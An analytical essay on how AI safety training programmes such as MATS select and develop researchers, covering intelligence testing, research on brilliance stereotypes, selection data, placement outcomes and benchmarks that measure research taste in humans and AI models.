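The Stanford student asked readers who believe in the g factor to consider how well it correlates with the things they care about. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment research. The closest figures come from graduate schools, where Skeptic puts the correlation between performance and scores on the GRE, an entrance exam, at 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, a student who scores one standard deviation above another will do better about 60% of the time.

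The true relationship is probably stronger, because graduate schools have already turned away many low scorers. Correlations weaken when researchers observe only people who have already passed a filter, an effect called range restriction. Even a correlation of 0.3 would help a programme choose 100 people from 2,000 applicants, but it would be a poor reason to tell one particular person to give up.

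Some people who accept ranking by intelligence think that other abilities can compensate for a low rank. *What can people not smart/technical/”competent” enough for AI research…* assumes that most people aren't clever enough for AI research. But it also claims, based on personal impression, that a sense of what is most important, in the right community, more than makes up for a deficit of 1.5 standard deviations in intelligence, or about 22 IQ points. It describes this sense as extremely rare, so the claim gives little support to the view that most of the job can be learned.

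The complaint about status is mostly about who does the judging. The writer who used the atomic theory examples pointed out that an assessor with only one conversation to go on may mistake nerves or an unfamiliar way of speaking for a lack of ability, and may favour people from prestigious universities. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence from several countries that people associate brilliance more with men than with women, and more with the rich than with the poor. In American studies, girls aged six and seven were less likely than boys their age to think of their own sex as "really, really smart", but five-year-old girls were not.

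These findings are a better argument against informal impressions than against tests. An assessor who marks a trial task without knowing who did it can't be swayed by the applicant's accent or university.

### Does talk of brilliance put people off?

The best-known evidence on deterrence is a study that Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues published in *Science* in January 2015. They asked academics in 30 disciplines how far success in their field depends on a raw ability that nobody can teach, and compared the answers with the share of American doctorates that went to women. The more strongly a field's members believed in innate talent, the lower women's share tended to be, with a correlation of about −0.6. Physics and philosophy, for example, emphasised brilliance more than psychology and education did, and had a lower share of women. The researchers attributed the pattern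 to a common stereotype that credits men with brilliance more than women. The pattern remained after they allowed for working hours, how selective each field was, and how far its work involved analysing systems rather than understanding people.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Perceptions Of Required Ability Act As A Proxy For Actual Required Ability* (2015) that academics may be right about what their fields require. Similarly, people's beliefs about who smokes would predict who gets lung cancer, but only because smoking causes it. Leslie's team had found no relationship between a field's GRE scores and its share of women, but they had combined the mathematics score with reading and writing. Alexander used the mathematics score alone and found a correlation of −0.82, stronger than the one for beliefs about required ability.

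The economists Ginther and Kahn made a similar argument that July in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, published in *Science*. They expanded Leslie's statistical model to include each field's average mathematics score, its average verbal score, and the ratio of the two. The estimated effect of beliefs then fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

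In *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, Cimpian and Leslie replied that the ratio adds almost no information to the two scores used to calculate it, so the model can't separate their effects. Statisticians usually worry when a standard measure of such overlap passes 10, and here it averaged more than 1,100. Taken literally, one of Ginther and Kahn's estimates meant that raising the ratio by one standard deviation would lower the share of women by 17 standard deviations. In 22 models with far less overlap, Cimpian and Leslie found that beliefs still predicted the share of women.

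This reply addresses Ginther and Kahn's preferred model but not the broader objection. When mathematics was the only test score in Cimpian and Leslie's model, its standardised effect was −0.63, compared with −0.37 for beliefs. Small modelling choices can also change the results because only 28 fields have usable scores. In a version without the ratio, Ginther and Kahn gave more weight to fields with more respondents and found no significant effect of beliefs. Cimpian and Leslie used the same two scores but gave more weight to fields whose members agreed with each other, and found a significant effect.

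Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, ran experiments with invented job advertisements to test whether talk of brilliance discourages people, which comparing fields can't show. Some advertisements asked for a high IQ and natural intelligence, and others for dedication and a strong work ethic. Among 194 people, women were less interested in the job that asked for brilliance, while the wording made no reliable difference to men.

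The researchers then told 399 other people whether the employees were 75% men or 75% women. Women expected to belong more in a mostly female job that asked for brilliance than in a mostly male job that asked for dedication. In the mostly male jobs, the wording did not significantly affect how much women expected to belong. The jobs were imaginary, and answers to the two questions that measured belonging were not very consistent with each other. But if real applicants respond the same way, a mostly male research group would need to do more than stop talking about genius to make women feel welcome.

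None of these studies can show whether alignment research requires brilliance. Bauer and colleagues take no position on whether any field does, because people act on the belief whether or not it is true. The experiments also didn't measure participants' ability, so they can't show whether the women who lost interest would have been good at the job.

### Losing people who would be good at other jobs

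AI safety also needs people who run organisations, advise governments and talk to the public. In August 2025, Chris Clay had recently finished a selective fellowship for pre-university students and had spent six months applying unsuccessfully to others. In *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in the field, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Each of those three accepted 2% of applicants or fewer. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills they most wanted to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

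The research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so anyone who enters the field through one must already be an excellent researcher. Clay suggests that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would just miss a place, could well be at the 99th in government work or advocacy.

The number of such people the field loses depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, a filter that admitted the top 5% of researchers would admit only 5% of the best advocates. If the correlation were 0.5, it would admit about 36% of the top 1% of advocates. A strong g factor would therefore weaken Clay's argument, but the filter would still turn away many good advocates.

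Clay also thinks that research fellowships give people an unfair advantage when they apply for other jobs. He imagines two candidates for a senior management post, one who went through MATS and rose to manage researchers, and another who has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Clay expects employers to see the former researcher as more committed to AI safety. *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* gives a reason to be wary of that preference: people who share values probably also think alike, which makes it harder for a group to notice its mistakes.

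An experienced hiring manager replied that they would also choose the former researcher, but because they thought management was easier to teach than technical understanding. They had trained researchers to manage people adequately, but didn't think they could teach the other applicant enough technical material to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation and seen them all drop out. Both relied on their own experience as evidence.

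## What training programmes and their selection data show

Training programmes keep records on thousands of applicants, which should be better evidence than one manager's memory. MATS publishes more of these records than most programmes do. For summer 2026, it offered each fellow twelve weeks with a mentor in Berkeley, London or online, plus a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and room and board. Fellows learn mostly by doing a supervised research project. About three quarters then stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

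About 2,200 people applied for that summer's cohort, MATS 10.0, and *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes how MATS chose among them. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then gave each of the rest a composite score based on written criteria. For experimental work, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

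MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, gave these figures in a discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

### Where the fellows end up

MATS took 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment research, though more than a third of those were working independently. Only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the share would have been 36%.

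A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, probably mostly from alumni who were doing well. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three, which are all about being known and trusted, received 75 mentions in total.

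After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS fellows judged that their research taste, meaning their judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, had improved by 1.35 points out of ten. Their skill was not measured independently, and having spent a winter trying to improve may have made them more likely to report progress.

One would expect MATS to have a high placement rate even if it taught nothing, because it picks about one applicant in twenty and prefers those who already look like researchers. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who got in. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in the field. MATS would report a placement rate of 80% whether 60 or 75 of them would have done so anyway, but the programme's effect would be 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second.

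Many fellows were probably heading for the field already. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 50% mentioned independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company (they could give several answers). But these answers cover only one summer, so they are a poor guide to the careers the fellows would have had.

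### The study nobody has published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS. None had published a comparison between the people it admitted and any other group. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on their own participants' answers.

A specialist proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. Application scores are noisy, so people just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good. If, for example, 80% of those just above it were working in the field eighteen months later, against 60% of those just below, admission probably caused most of the gap.

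The specialist had some evidence that early impressions are noisy. A senior researcher had looked back at 60 junior researchers and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed at first and later. The changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. That counts against the claim that a good judge can recognise the ability early, though the evidence comes from only one judge.

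A MATS staff member replied that the programme exists to get strong people into the field sooner, so it deliberately takes the best applicants, whether or not they would have entered the field without it. The staff member added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had studied MATS's impact in detail but kept the results private. When someone else suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, the staff member objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but the specialist's design looks back at past applicants and wouldn't change who gets in.

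Sample size is a bigger obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 60%, a simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 in each group, which is roughly nine MATS cohorts, and most of those fellows weren't near the cutoff. The specialist therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes.

The comparison would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who had worked with another programme said it runs mostly for its best three participants, who may well have more impact than the other twelve combined. The specialist answered that such people are the most likely to succeed without help.

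Even a large effect on careers wouldn't prove that fellows had learned anything, since employers may hire former fellows because MATS selected them. To separate skill from reputation, researchers would have to give former fellows and non-fellows the same research task and grade the results without knowing who had been a fellow.

### What predicted the mentors' ratings

MATS's data are more informative about how well anyone can pick good researchers from their applications. MATS (2026) is a May 2026 overview of 31 analyses. It names no author, but someone evidently made it in or for MATS, since it draws on MATS's own applications, mentor ratings and alumni survey, and one analysis refers to "our composite".

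Applicants to three cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to early 2026, took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with the admission results. When an applicant who passed the admission bar was paired at random with one who didn't, the one who passed had the higher coding score 71%, 70% and 78% of the time in the three cohorts. This figure, known as the AUC, would be 50% for a useless test and 100% for a perfect one.

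The same scores did not predict how mentors rated fellows during the programme. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, and with only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, none differed significantly from zero.

Coding skill may still be useful in research. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so range restriction weakens the correlation. If a test had a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admitted the top 5% on that test, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.21 because their scores would be closer together.

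MATS did not admit on this test alone, so the real effect is smaller. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the AUCs imply that applicants who passed the bar scored about 0.75 to 1.1 standard deviations higher on average than those who didn't. If MATS had taken the top 5% on the test, the gap would have been more than two standard deviations.

Selecting on several criteria also distorts the correlation, because an applicant with a weak coding score gets in only if the rest of the application is strong. Suppose coding has a correlation of 0.3 with research performance, some other visible quality has a correlation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. If a programme admits the top 5% of applicants on the sum of the two, the correlation between coding and performance among its fellows will be about −0.07, similar to those MATS found. Coding matters in this example, but the programme gives it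 too much weight. MATS's recommendation to drop the test or rely on it less is therefore reasonable even if coding matters.

The rest of the application predicted ratings somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the features together account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. (The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25%, which is true of only one cohort.) Even these figures overstate the features' predictive power, since seven useless features would account for about 10% of the variation among 67 people by chance. No feature was a strong predictor in every cohort.

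In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. A publication record makes ability easy to see, but that ability could come from earlier training as easily as from innate talent.

The 2026 composite score was better at predicting which applicants mentors would want. Its AUC was 0.82 among all applicants for experimental work but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. Some of that drop occurs because finalists' scores fall within a narrower range. The higher figure is also partly circular, because mentors rarely ranked people whom the score had already eliminated. Among 87 applicants who also took a work test designed by the AI company Anthropic, the composite barely correlated with the results (0.05), though these applicants had also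 passed a strict filter.

Some people did well after failing the screen. Those who failed included fourteen trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Mentors ranked eight of the fourteen, mostly through Nanda's process. He may have seen ability that an application form can't show, or he may just prefer people he has trained.

People who apply to MATS again also do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have learned something since their last attempt, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. MATS doesn't yet have the records to tell which.

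Only the 2026 cohort has data on a test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade, 28% and 21% of those with the next two, and 12% of those with the lowest. The scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the test seems to measure something the rest of the application doesn't. But adding it to the composite raised the AUC by only about 0.05, and the margin of error for that gain includes zero in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*

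So far, the taste test is known to predict only whom mentors choose, because when MATS ran the analysis, the 2026 fellows had just started and nobody had rated their work. Another problem is that the 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools on the test averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's 64.4.

### Do the ratings measure the right ability?

A mentor's rating is a useful standard only if mentors value the right things. Commenters on Kidd's post argued about whether they do. Kidd had said that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. A critic replied that the typical fellow had obviously got worse, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

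Kidd disagreed, citing the falling acceptance rate and consistent rises in mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. The critic answered that a low acceptance rate is not reassuring, because a prestigious programme attracts more people who have learned to look like what it wants. The critic also guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else.

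Kidd largely accepted that description of the mentors but saw it as a good thing. He said most of the technical mentors the critic respected seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic agreed that people often can, and was more worried about recruiting those who don't care deeply about the danger. Both thought taste is at least partly learnable, despite disagreeing about nearly everything else in the programme, but neither offered data.

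The ratings had hardly risen when Kidd wrote. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating is 7.20 out of 10 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter and 7.16 for summer 2025. The next cohort averaged 7.52. Flat ratings don't settle the argument either, because the mentors changed and may have rated each cohort against its own average.

Mentors marked fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the four marks. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow gives her higher marks on everything. The ratings therefore can't reliably distinguish someone who runs experiments well from someone who knows which ones matter. If many mentors lack that judgement themselves, as the critic believed,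 they too face Paul Graham's Design Paradox and can't reliably recognise it in others.

In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower marks for commitment (correlations of about −0.3), which fits the critic's worry. But admitting weak coders only when they are impressive in other ways would produce the same pattern.

A fellow who attended in the summers of 2023 and 2025 remembered fewer very incompetent people in the later group, but also fewer who were really impressive. A strict filter for conventional skills could have this effect. The loss would outweigh the gain if a few people produce most of the value in alignment research. Another mentor in the discussion thought most of the projects at a recent MATS showcase were shallow, and pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily see. This mentor had started choosing people who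 would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme.

### Measuring research taste directly

Researchers have begun to measure research taste without relying on mentors, mainly to test AI systems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests only the last two. The participant gets a fixed problem, such as how to select training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so the participant's coding skill matters little. The participant repeats this process until they have used 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip.

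Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each of eight tasks, and compared Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half as much computing time to get equally good results. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'.

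The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The researchers also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no ideas new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

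All eight tasks had a clear score and quick feedback, which most alignment theory lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

Skill at choosing problems is much harder to score because there are no known correct answers. Anthropic's TASTE, a 2026 benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, uses experts' opinions instead. The best model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. But Anthropic reached that level of human agreement only by having its experts discuss the proposals and keeping the judgements they were confident about. Before that, its experts agreed with outside researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.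 A newcomer who learns taste from one mentor may therefore be learning that mentor's preferences.

If models keep getting better at designing experiments, programmes will have less reason to select people for that skill. Kidd expects that mentors may then put more weight on knowledge of AI safety strategy.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested each expert's existing ability and trained nobody, so the results can't show whether people can learn taste. A similar test could show this if fellows and narrowly rejected applicants both took it before and after the programme. At TasteVal's average cost per expert, testing 100 people twice would cost about $1.8 million.
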